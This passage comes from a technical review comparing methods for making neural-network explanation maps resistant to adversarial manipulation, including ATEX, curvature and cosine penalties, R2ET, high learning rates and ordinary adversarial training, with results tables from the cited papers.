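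It matters where the developer substitutes softplus for ReLU. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) makes the substitution throughout the model in its experiments, for training, maps and attacks. But smoothing is itself a defence, since a smaller $\beta$ lowers the upper limit on curvature if the weights stay the same size. A fair test of the extra training therefore needs an equally smooth baseline model without it, and the paper uses one. Ivankay and colleagues instead kept ReLU for the predictions and maps, and used softplus's second derivative only where the attack needed it, so the maps are still those of the real network.

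The choice of $\beta$ also affects how stable a model appears to be. For a unit with an input of 0.1, the second derivative is about 0.25 when $\beta = 1$ but about 0.005 when $\beta = 100$, because the bump around zero is so narrow. Ivankay and colleagues found that changing $\beta$ considerably changed the measured stability of an undefended MNIST model. At extreme values the second derivatives vanished and the attack failed, so the model would appear stable only because the attack was weak.

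Substituting a smooth function doesn't make the optimisation easy, either. When Chen and colleagues stopped training IG-NORM on MNIST, the prediction loss was around 1 and the map term was still between 10 and 20. Training was very unstable with deeper networks. They suspected that the cause was the second derivatives or network architectures unsuited to stable maps. The published results come from models that had only partly minimised the loss.

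### What the original papers reported

Chen and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and Flower (17 kinds of flower). They ran the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on Integrated Gradients maps and counted how many of the 100 most important pixels (1,000 for Flower) were still in the top group afterwards. Sarkar and colleagues used the same datasets and measures. Each cell below gives the percentage of top pixels that stayed in the group, with the clean accuracy, also in per cent, in brackets.

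| Dataset | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM | CACR and WACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.6 (99.2) | 62.6 (98.4) | 71.4 (98.7) | 72.5 (98.3) | 81.0 (98.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.0 (90.9) | 46.1 (85.7) | 59.2 (85.1) | 72.1 (85.4) | 81.5 (85.5) |
| GTSRB | 54.2 (98.6) | 68.9 (97.6) | 74.8 (97.0) | 74.0 (95.7) | 77.2 (97.6) |
| Flower | 8.1 (86.8) | 55.9 (83.8) | 64.7 (85.3) | 66.3 (82.4) | 69.5 (83.1) |

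The best evidence for training on manipulated explanations is that every map term improved the overlap on every dataset, usually with clean accuracy close to that of ordinary adversarial training. But the map term's contribution varied a lot between datasets. Ordinary adversarial training achieved about a fifth of IG-SUM-NORM's gain on Fashion-MNIST and about four fifths on Flower.

The results are more mixed on Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the pixels. IG-SUM-NORM beat ordinary adversarial training on all four datasets, but IG-NORM did slightly worse than it on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. The Flower test set also has only 136 images. Chen and colleagues report 47.1% accuracy under attack there for IG-SUM-NORM and 41.9% for ordinary adversarial training, a difference of seven images.

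Architecture may matter as much as the loss. When Sarkar and colleagues repeated the Flower test with a much wider network, the overlap for ordinary adversarial training rose from 55.9% to 80.8%. That is a bigger improvement than adding any map term produced on the small network, although other settings changed too. Their own method reached 95.5% overlap on the wide network, with a clean accuracy of 90.3% compared with 93.9% for an undefended model.

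Ivankay and colleagues also used harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, the overlap rose from 17% without a defence to 66% with ordinary adversarial training, 86% with AAT and 90% with AdvAAT, while clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 80.3%, 73.7% and 72.2% respectively. A rival method that trains the gradient to resemble the image had a published overlap of 93% with almost no loss of accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, AAT reached an overlap of 91%, compared with 81% for ordinary adversarial training, and clean accuracy dropped by less than a point.

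That AAT model had stable maps but got almost every prediction wrong when someone attacked its predictions, which supports the claim that maps and predictions need separate treatment. But Ivankay and colleagues concluded that making predictions resistant also helps the maps, while the reverse is true only to a limited extent. A developer who cares about both could take that as a reason to start with ordinary adversarial training.

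The attacks in these tests may have been too weak. Ivankay and colleagues evaluated their models with 7-step attacks, restarted three times, and had used the same number of steps in training. Chen and colleagues used 50 or 100 steps. Hahnemann and colleagues needed 200, though they were attacking Grad-CAM and aiming for a chosen target map. When Hahnemann and colleagues retested the approach in 2026, attacks that preserved the prediction and used a square as the target still succeeded on over 98% of maps from X-PGD-AT and from a Grad-CAM adaptation of Chen and colleagues' method, compared with under 1% for ordinary adversarial training. They did not retest the regularisers of Sarkar and colleagues.

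## The case for stabilising explanations without an attack in training

Explanation-aware adversarial training takes a lot of computation because the developer has to attack the training images again every time the weights change. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that it can also lead to an arms race. The training inputs come from one particular attack, so once the model resists it, attackers move to a stronger one and the developer has to retrain.

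The alternative is to train the model directly to have low curvature around every image, without simulating an attacker. An attacker then shouldn't be able to change the explanation much, whatever their goal.

### Smoothing the model

*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* lowers the limit on a softplus network's curvature by combining a small $\beta$ with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. It also adds the size of the Hessian to the training loss as a penalty. In tests with random noise, the explanation maps changed less when this penalty counted for more in the loss.

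The full Hessian of a 224-by-224 colour photograph has about 23 billion entries, so developers estimate its size instead, by comparing the gradients at the image and at a slightly shifted copy. This needs second derivatives that are not zero, which rules out ReLU networks if the map shows the gradient of a class score. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, get around this by using the prediction loss. The class scores are piecewise linear, but the softmax that turns them into probabilities $p$ is curved. If the columns of $W$ are the input gradients of the scores, the Hessian of the loss is

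$$\tilde{H} = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

Smooth surface regularisation adds the largest eigenvalue of $\tilde{H}$ to the training loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, and finding it doesn't require an attack.

The formula leaves out the boundaries between a ReLU network's linear pieces, which are the only places where the gradient of its score changes. The penalty also depends on the model's confidence. With two classes, the middle factor scales with $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. A model can therefore lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming smoother.

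Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images. Their penalty gave more stable maps than normal training on nearly every measure and did about as well as ordinary adversarial training. IG-NORM, which does run an attack during training, gave the most stable maps but was slow to train and lost accuracy.

### ATEX

ATEX, short for adversarial training on explanations, avoids second derivatives altogether. Despite the name, it samples its training points instead of searching for the worst ones. Tang, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*. It starts from a trained model $f$ and trains a new model $g$ to copy its predictions, with extra conditions around each image $x$:

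1. Compute a SmoothGrad map of $f$ at $x$ and scale it to length 1. Call this direction $v$.
2. Move a random distance $s$ forwards or backwards along $v$, to $x^a = x + s\,v$.
3. Draw random noise $u$ and remove the part that points along $v$, which leaves $w = u - (u\cdot v)\,v$. Move a random distance $t$ from $x^a$ in this direction, to $x^b = x^a + t\,w/\|w\|$.
4. Train $g$ to give the same prediction at $x^b$ as $f$ gives at $x^a$.

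The loss for one image is

$$J = L\big(g(x), f(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_{x^a}\sum_{x^b} L\big(g(x^b), f(x^a)\big)$$

where $L$ measures how far apart two predictions are and $\alpha$ is a weight.

If the output of $g$ stays the same when the input moves at right angles to $v$, its slope in those directions is zero, so its gradient can only point along $v$. Imposing this condition at several points along $v$ extends the result to a region around the image. In that region $g$ behaves like $\sigma(v\cdot x)$ for some increasing function $\sigma$, and its gradient is $\sigma'(v\cdot x)\,v$. An attacker can change the length of this gradient but not its direction, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same.

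The loss compares only predictions. The direction $v$ comes from the frozen old model, so the developer never has to differentiate an explanation map. SmoothGrad supplies the direction because the plain gradient is too noisy to be a good target.

For the rippled function $x_1 + 0.05\sin(100\,x_2)$, SmoothGrad points almost exactly along $x_1$. Moving at right angles to that changes $x_2$, so the new model learns not to depend on $x_2$. This removes the ripple and makes the gradient $(1, 0)$ everywhere, while changing the output by at most 0.05. But ATEX has little effect on finer ripples, even though they can change the gradient's direction just as much. If the ripple is ten times smaller, the output differences that ATEX penalises are also ten times smaller, and with a squared-error loss the penalty is a hundred times smaller.

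Tang and colleagues tested ATEX on small networks with two convolutional layers. They compared it with a softplus network with no other defence, and with directly penalising changes in the gradient map at points near each image. The table gives the rank correlation between the maps before and after an untargeted attack on Fashion-MNIST.

| Largest perturbation | ATEX accuracy | ATEX | Softplus only | Direct map penalty |
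|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.884 | 0.766 | 0.708 | 0.751 |
| 0.04 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.622 | 0.722 |
| 0.08 | 0.870 | 0.686 | 0.536 | 0.655 |

ATEX's advantage over softplus grew with the size of the attack. The direct penalty gave similar stability to ATEX but took 6.1 seconds per batch instead of 1.2, so most of ATEX's benefit over the direct penalty is speed.

On MNIST, accuracy stayed near 0.99 with ATEX, but the gains in stability were smaller. ATEX did worse than softplus alone in one setting, a targeted attack with the smallest perturbation, where 69.9% of the most important pixels stayed in the top group, compared with 73.2% for softplus. These tests also favour ATEX a little because its sampling range always matched the size of the attack, which a real developer would have to guess.

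### Normalised maps and the cosine criterion

Software rescales a map before displaying it, typically so that the values fill the range from 0 to 255, so a user sees only the relative sizes of the map's scores. *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (Joo, Jeong and colleagues, 2023) points out that Hessian penalties do not account for this rescaling. If a developer multiplies the weights and biases of the last layer by 0.01, every class score shrinks by that factor. The gradient, the Hessian and the distance between the clean and attacked gradients shrink by the same factor, but the predicted class and the displayed map do not change.

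In the rippled example, the attack moves the gradient from $(1, 5)$ to $(1, 0)$, a distance of 5. After the rescaling, it moves the gradient from $(0.01, 0.05)$ to $(0.01, 0)$, a distance of 0.05. A penalty on distance would fall a hundredfold, but the attack still turns the gradient by 79 degrees. The prediction loss limits this rescaling, because smaller scores mean less confident predictions, but some of the apparent progress in training can still come from shrinking the gradient.

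Joo and colleagues therefore measure the angle between the gradients:

$$\Gamma_{\cos}(x,\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \cos\angle\big(\nabla f(x+\delta),\, \nabla f(x)\big)\Big)$$

This is 0 if the gradients point the same way and 1 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. For a small step of length $r$, they prove that it is at most about

$$\frac{r\,\|H\|}{\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|}$$

The curvature thus has to be small relative to the gradient. A Hessian penalty controls only the curvature, and training can shrink the gradient just as fast.

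The cosine criterion has its own weakness, since a gradient can keep its direction while shrinking to almost nothing at the edge of the sampled region, and then flip just beyond it. The full loss therefore penalises both the angle and the distance:

$$\ell(x) + \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\lambda_{\cos}\,\Gamma_{\cos}(x,\delta) + \lambda_2\,\big\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\big\|\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is uniform random noise. Joo and colleagues draw only one sample per image at each update and treat the clean gradient as a constant, which speeds up training by about 25%. Every network in their experiments, including the undefended ones, used softplus with $\beta = 3$.

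To test whether a map still points to useful pixels, they started with a blank image, added the original pixels back in the map's order of importance and recorded the model's average probability for the correct class. A good map ranks the decisive pixels near the top and so gets a high score. They then repeated the test using the order from an attacked image's map. The attack ran for 100 steps, changed each pixel by at most 2/255 and was designed to produce a map shaped like a picture frame.

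| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Similarity under random noise | Score, clean map | Score, attacked map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no penalty | 94.0 | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Hessian | 93.3 | 0.864 | 46.6 | 38.3 |
| CIFAR-10, distance | 93.3 | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, distance and cosine | 93.0 | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100, no penalty | 79.0 | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
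| ImageNet-100, Hessian | 78.9 | 0.830 | 42.4 | 33.6 |
| ImageNet-100, distance | 78.0 | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| ImageNet-100, distance and cosine | 78.0 | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the combined penalty cut the damage from the attack from 9.1 points to 4.5. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the damage fell only from 10.0 points to 8.2, so most of the improvement in the final score came from better clean maps. The distance penalty alone accounts for much of the gain on both datasets.

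On CIFAR-10, training with the combined penalty took about 4 times as long as normal training. The Hessian penalty took 9 times as long, and input gradient alignment, which runs an attack during training, took 26 times as long. ATEX took only about twice as long as normal training, but on a small CIFAR-10 network it barely changed the similarity under noise (0.771, compared with 0.760 without a defence) and did not improve the score under attack.

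If the weight on the cosine term is too large, the maps break and highlight the edges in the picture whatever the input. These maps are very stable but score low in the pixel test, so a developer who tuned this method only for stability could choose a model with broken maps.

### Protecting the top of the ranking

Users often see only the few most important features, such as the top eight details of a credit applicant. Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that the distance between two sets of feature scores is a poor measure of how much such explanations change. Suppose three features score 0.50, 0.48 and 0.10 and the user sees only the top one. Swapping the two leading scores shows the user a different feature, although the scores move by a distance of less than 0.03. Raising the top score to 0.90 moves them by 0.40, but the user sees no difference.

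They call the gap between two features' scores $g_{ij}(x) = h_i(x) - h_j(x)$, where $i$ ranks above $j$ on the clean input. The thickness of the pair is the average gap along a straight line from $x$ to an altered input $x'$, averaged over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of altered inputs:

$$\Theta_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\int_0^1 g_{ij}\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\,dt\right]$$

Explanation thickness for the top $k$ features is the average of $\Theta_{ij}$ over all pairs with $i$ in the top $k$ and $j$ outside it. An earlier version of the work, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022), began with the share of the line on which the order holds. This share is closer to what a user cares about, but it jumps whenever two features swap places, so gradient descent can't optimise it.

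Computing the thickness exactly would require many altered inputs and many points on each line. Chen, Guo and colleagues replace it with a lower bound that uses only the clean input:

$$\Theta_{ij} \;\ge\; g_{ij}(x) - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\big\|H_i(x) - H_j(x)\big\|$$

$H_i$ is the gradient of feature $i$'s score, which for gradient maps is a row of the Hessian, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance the attacker can move the input. The bound suggests making the gaps large and the curvature small, which is the loss of their method, R2ET:

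$$\ell(x) - \lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k} g_{ij}(x) + \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|$$

R2ET takes two extra backward passes per update, whereas adversarial training may take 40 attack steps. With $\lambda_1 = 0$, R2ET is the ordinary Hessian penalty. R2ET treats curvature as harmful only relative to the gap between features, and the cosine criterion treats it as harmful only relative to the length of the gradient.

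The bound is approximate because it uses the curvature at $x$ for nearby points too. In the rippled function at $x_2 = 0$, the second feature leads by 4 and the Hessian is zero, so the bound gives a thickness of at least 4. But the average lead over the step to $x_2 = 0.0157$ is about 2.2, and by the end of the step the order has reversed.

Chen, Guo and colleagues also prove a guarantee against every attack, whatever its method. No ranking changes as long as

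$$\|\delta\| \;\le\; \min_{i,j}\; \frac{g_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x') - H_j(x')\|}$$

This one does use the largest curvature in the whole neighbourhood, but the training loss doesn't control it. When they tried to optimise the ratio directly, training was less stable and had difficulty converging. They also show that R2ET is equivalent to a form of adversarial training, although the attacker in the proof may choose a separate perturbation for each pair of features. A real attacker has to use the same one for all of them.

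The tests measured the percentage of top features that stayed in the top group under an attack on the ranking itself. This group had eight features for tables of personal records (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) and 50 for images and brain networks (ADHD).

| Dataset | Features | No defence | Softplus | Hessian penalty | Adversarial training | R2ET | R2ET, gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
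| Bank | 18 | 83.0 | 95.4 | 78.4 | 80.0 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS | 16 | 84.2 | 99.5 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 59.0 | 62.9 | 85.2 | 56.0 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 66.5 | 67.2 | 77.1 | 61.6 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| ADHD | 6,555 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 60.7 |

R2ET clearly helped on the brain networks, but on the two image datasets it did about as well as the Hessian penalty alone. A variant that compares fewer pairs reached 78.0% on CIFAR-10. On the small tables, softplus did very well without extra training, and on one of them, Bank, the full version of R2ET did worse than no defence. Chen, Guo and colleagues recommend dropping the curvature term when there are few features.

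The poor figures for adversarial training warrant some caution because the version tested was a fast one, with roughly the same training budget as R2ET and no penalty on the explanation map in its loss. The comparison suggests that R2ET is better when the training budget is small, but it provides little evidence about the more compute-intensive methods that attack the map and penalise changes in it.

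There is better evidence that thickness measures something useful. On COMPAS, the number of steps an attacker needed to push a feature out of the top group correlated at 0.89 with the input's thickness, but at only 0.06 with the size of the Hessian.

### Stability from ordinary training

All of these methods add a term to the loss. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, find that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, can produce stable maps without an added term if the learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each weight update) is high enough.

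Near a minimum with curvature $c$, the loss in one weight $\theta$ is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}c\,\theta^2$, and an update with learning rate $\eta$ turns $\theta$ into $(1 - \eta c)\,\theta$. The weight shrinks only if $\eta c$ is below 2. Training can therefore settle in a minimum with a curvature of up to 200 at a learning rate of 0.01, but only up to 20 at 0.1. Large steps thus push the model towards flat regions.

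Flat here means that the loss changes slowly with the weights, whereas stable maps require low curvature with respect to the input. The first layer connects the two. It computes $Wx$, so shifting the input by $\delta$ has the same effect as adding $(W\delta)\,x^{\top}/\|x\|^2$ to the weights. If $\lambda_W$ is the largest curvature of an image's loss with respect to these weights, the largest curvature with respect to the input is at most

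$$\frac{\|W\|^2}{\|x\|^2}\,\lambda_W$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version for whole networks. Their proof assumes that training has nearly converged, that the loss is smooth and that a ratio of activations to weights, summed over the layers, doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Under these conditions, a higher learning rate lowers the average input curvature or leaves it unchanged, though the curvature can still rise for individual images.

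They trained two networks from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked the normalised gradient maps. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches. Sensitivity in the table is roughly the distance between the maps before and after the attack, with a maximum of 2.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
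|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus added after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

The high learning rate matched the input-gradient penalty in about a quarter of the training time. The ResNet-50 with softplus added after training had perfectly stable maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. Adversarial training used an attack that needs little compute and no map penalty, so this experiment also leaves out the strongest versions of adversarial training. Results also varied widely, for example 0.61 ± 0.5 for the normal ResNet-50. Mehrpanah and colleagues haven't tested the approach on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers.

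The gain often disappears when the map comes from a transformer's attention weights instead of its gradients. These weights control how much each patch draws on the others, and a softmax makes them add up to 1. If the weights are spread evenly over 196 patches and an attacker can't concentrate them, the map can't change. If nearly all the weight can sit on one patch, the attacker may be able to shift it to another. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the largest possible change grows with the layer's ability to concentrate its weight. High learning rates, which stabilise gradient maps, increase this ability by enlarging the matrices that produce the attention weights, so they can make attention maps easier to manipulate.

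In the researchers' tests, replacing softmax attention with a form whose weights don't have to add up to 1 restored the benefit, though this depended heavily on the choice of activation function. The replacement also prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights. The researchers present it as a way to check the explanation and don't recommend it as a finished solution.

### Whether samples can replace an attack

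The main objection to sampling methods is that random points rarely resemble an attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may miss adversarial examples when an input has many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random perturbation typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any particular direction. If the model is sharply curved in one direction and flat in all the others, an attacker who finds that direction changes the gradient about 55 times as much as random noise of the same length.

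The noise does still detect the curvature. For random steps of length $r$ in $n$ dimensions, the average squared change in the gradient is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|H\delta\|^2 = \frac{r^2}{n}\,\|H\|_F^2$$

where $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the Hessian's entries. Driving this to zero would remove the curvature in every direction, including the attacker's. In practice training stops well before zero, and a single sharp direction contributes so little to the average that much of it can survive. ATEX has the same difficulty, because its sideways steps are random within the space at right angles to the map.

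A penalty on the largest eigenvalue targets the worst direction, but only at the image itself, so it can miss curvature a short step away, as in the rippled function. An attack during training takes more computation because it searches for both the worst direction and the worst distance.

Joo and colleagues describe the aim of their method as "probable robustness", and one of their results supports the objection. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the attack lowered the pixel-test score of the combined penalty, which trains on noise, by 7.5 points, from 43.3 to 35.8. It lowered the score of input gradient alignment, which trains against an attack, by only 3.9 points, from 37.9 to 34.0. The model trained on noise still had the better maps under attack because it started higher, but its lead shrank. A longer attack might have lowered both scores further.

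The results for noise penalties also conflict. The distance penalty made maps harder to manipulate in these tests, but the noise penalty in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment made them easier to manipulate. The reason is unclear, so a developer who uses such a penalty would still need to test the finished model with a strong attack.

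## The case that ordinary adversarial training is enough

Some researchers think stable explanation maps need no special training. An explanation method computes its map from the model, so if the model is hard to disturb, its maps should be too. A developer who already trains a model to resist attacks on its predictions would then get stable maps without extra work.

Ordinary adversarial training is enough, almost by definition, against attacks that need a wrong prediction. Explanation-preserving and dual attacks both have to change the predicted class, so both fail if no change within the limit $\varepsilon$ can do that, regardless of their effect on the explanation map. Real hardened models achieve this only partly, but any image that is safe from every prediction attack of a given size is also safe from every dual attack of that size. The disagreement is about prediction-preserving attacks.

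### Tan and Tian's theorem

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines that of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". For other models, they prove that combining the model with a kernel (in SmoothGrad, averaging over nearby inputs) makes its explanations strictly more stable, though possibly less faithful. They report that experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures agree with the theory.

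*What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey by Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), describes the theorem as a guarantee that robust models have more robust explanations than their non-robust counterparts. The survey groups Tan and Tian's definition of a robust explanation with others based on Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if moving the input a distance $r$ never changes the output by more than $Lr$.

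A short argument for SmoothGrad shows how a map can inherit stability from a model's outputs. Assume that the class score $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and that SmoothGrad averages over infinitely many noisy copies. Integration by parts then turns the average gradient into an average of outputs:

$$h(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\xi)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\, f(x+\xi)\big]$$

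The right-hand side contains no derivatives, so the map can change only if the outputs do. When the input moves by $\delta$, each output changes by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and the average size of the noise along any one direction is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{L\,\|\delta\|}{\sigma}$$

Halving $L$ halves this limit.

A similar argument works for removal-based methods, which score a feature by how much the output changes when someone removes it. If removal means replacing the feature with a fixed value, each score is the difference between two outputs. A step of length $r$ changes each output by at most $Lr$, so it changes the score by at most $2Lr$. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, likewise find that lowering a model's Lipschitz constant makes these scores more stable.

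The SmoothGrad limit has two weaknesses as an argument for ordinary adversarial training. First, it holds only if the model's outputs are stable everywhere the noise reaches, but the training only covers inputs close to the training images. A typical $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range, while Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20%. Second, the limit grows without bound as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero and SmoothGrad becomes the plain gradient, so the argument guarantees nothing for plain gradient maps.

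### The gradient map as an attack direction

There is a more direct link between gradient maps and attacks on predictions. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step attack that computes the gradient of the prediction loss and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its sign. *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* proves that, without the sign step, the perturbation is proportional to the gradient map. If $p_c(x)$ is the model's probability for the correct class $c$, the loss is $-\log p_c(x)$ and its gradient is

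$$\nabla_x\big(-\log p_c(x)\big) = -\frac{1}{p_c(x)}\,\nabla_x\, p_c(x)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient map of the probability multiplied by a negative number, so the pixels that matter most according to the map are the ones an attacker should change most to lower the probability.

This result is exact at a single point if the map explains the probability. A map of the raw class score, before the softmax, can point in a different direction because the loss also depends on the scores of the other classes. FGSM also discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components by taking only their signs. Gradients of $(1, 5)$ and $(5, 1)$ rank two features in opposite orders, but FGSM makes the same move for both. The attack that Mądry and colleagues use in training also takes the sign at every step.

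The proof equates the map at $x$ with the most damaging small step from $x$, but it doesn't cover nearby points. Ordinary adversarial training makes the step from $x$ less damaging, which tends to shorten the gradient. The most damaging step from a neighbouring point could still go in a completely different direction.

Tang and colleagues, who proved the result, use it to argue almost the reverse of the view in this section. They say that defending against the most threatening perturbation is not enough, because a prediction with an unstable map may be open to attack from several directions. To test this, they ran ATEX on a classifier, trained it further on the original data plus 50,000 FGSM examples, and attacked it again. Its predictions resisted the new attack better after more rounds of ATEX. This supports a link between the two properties, but it only shows that making the maps more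 stable can help protect the predictions. FGSM is also a weak attack by current standards, since it takes a single step.

### Outputs can be stable while the gradient turns

Wang and colleagues identify Lipschitz continuity of the gradient, which amounts to a limit on curvature, as the condition for stable gradient maps. Stable outputs don't guarantee this. If the output has Lipschitz constant $L$, the gradient's length is at most $L$, but the gradient could still reverse direction within an arbitrarily short step.

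The rippled function $f = x_1 + 0.05\sin(100\,x_2)$ shows the problem. Suppose the model predicts one class when $f$ is positive and the other when it is negative, and an attacker can move each feature by up to 0.02. At $(1, 0)$, $f$ is 1 and the attacker can lower it only to 0.93, so the prediction is safe. But a step of 0.0157 in $x_2$, which is within the same limit, changes the gradient from $(1, 5)$ to $(1, 0)$.

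The same attacker can lower the output of the linear model $f = x_1 + 6x_2$ from 1 to 0.86, twice the drop in the previous model, so the linear model's predictions are easier to attack. But its gradient is $(1, 6)$ everywhere, so no attack on the input can change its map. The previous model has a more stable output but a less stable map, so a guarantee for plain gradient maps has to assume something about the gradient as well as the output.

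Ordinary adversarial training would still discourage the ripple somewhat. With the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-f})$, the attacker can raise the loss at $(1, 0)$ to 0.333. Without the ripple, the highest loss would be 0.319, so removing it lowers the worst-case loss by 0.014. If the ripple has a tenth of the amplitude and ten times the frequency, removing it lowers that loss by only 0.0014, but the gradient swings by as much as before. Training on predictions therefore does much less to discourage fine ripples than coarse ones.

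Averaging fixes much of this, since SmoothGrad barely changes over the attacker's step and changes even less with the finer ripple. The case that ordinary adversarial training is enough is therefore stronger for SmoothGrad and removal-based maps than for the plain gradient.

The gap also affects how well a map describes the model. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) study infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the change in output when someone alters the features. They prove that if a map is much more sensitive to small input changes than the model is, the worst infidelity near that input is at least as large as the difference between the two sensitivities. Subhash and colleagues note that gradients are often less stable than the model they explain.

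A defender of ordinary adversarial training could reply that the ripple is artificial. Normal training doesn't obviously reward a network for ripples too fine to affect its predictions, and if real ripples are mostly coarse, adversarial training on predictions would remove them. The CIFAR-10 results from Ivankay and colleagues are consistent with this, since ordinary adversarial training alone made the maps much more stable. Experiments are needed to determine whether the gap matters for real networks.

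### The study of loss landscapes

Chen, Huang and colleagues set out to test what they call the prevailing conclusion, that predictions and explanations become resistant together. Models whose predictions resist attack are known to have a flat loss landscape, meaning that the prediction loss changes little as the input moves. They asked whether the same is true of an explanation loss, which they defined as the distance between an altered image's map and the map of another image that the attacker wants to imitate:

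$$\mathcal{L}_e = \|h(x_v + \delta) - h(x_t)\|$$

Here $x_v$ is the image under attack and $x_t$ is the target image. The 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 give about 100 million such pairs, too many to attack. The researchers therefore grouped the images into ten clusters using a pretrained network's features, and took 15 images close to the centre of each cluster. They ran the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues on all 22,350 pairs of these 150 images. They measured stability by the explanation loss left after the attack, where higher is better.

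To see the loss landscape, the researchers added random noise of increasing size to the images and plotted the explanation loss. When TRADES training gave more weight to robustness, the explanation maps started further from the target, which raised the whole curve but did not flatten it.

They then tried to change the maps without changing how well the predictions resisted attack. Their method, SEP, adds one term to ordinary adversarial training:

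$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEP}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda\,\|h(x+\zeta) - h(x)\|$$

The altered image $\tilde{x}$ comes from an attack on the prediction, and $\zeta$ is random noise. The extra term penalises changes in the explanation map when $\lambda$ is positive and rewards them when it is negative. On a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was about 35% with the penalty, with the reward and with neither. The explanation loss after the attack was $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the penalty, $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$ with the reward and $6.9 \times 10^{-7}$ with neither. Results were broadly similar across five datasets, four architectures and three explanation methods, and when training and testing used different explanation methods. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that resistance to attacks on predictions and resistance to attacks on explanations may not be strongly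 correlated.

The measure weakens this conclusion, because the explanation loss after an attack depends heavily on how far apart the two maps were to begin with, and that depends on their shape. If every map's scores add up to 1, two maps that each put everything on a different single pixel are about 1.41 apart, while two maps that spread their scores evenly over different sets of 100 pixels are only 0.14 apart, although neither pair overlaps. Chen, Huang and colleagues observe that the penalty makes the model use more pixels and the reward makes it use fewer, which could explain much of the difference in explanation loss between the two.

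The share of the starting distance that the attacker closes is a fairer comparison, and it can be calculated from the published averages. The table gives this percentage for ResNet-18, with accuracy under a prediction attack in brackets. A lower percentage means the map was harder to move towards the target.

| Dataset | Normal training | Ordinary adversarial training | With map penalty | With map reward |
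|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 (0.0) | 15 (94.6) | 36 (91.6) | 12 (94.0) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46 (0.0) | 29 (67.1) | 31 (56.5) | 6 (57.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 (0.0) | 32 (29.1) | 33 (29.7) | 48 (29.3) |
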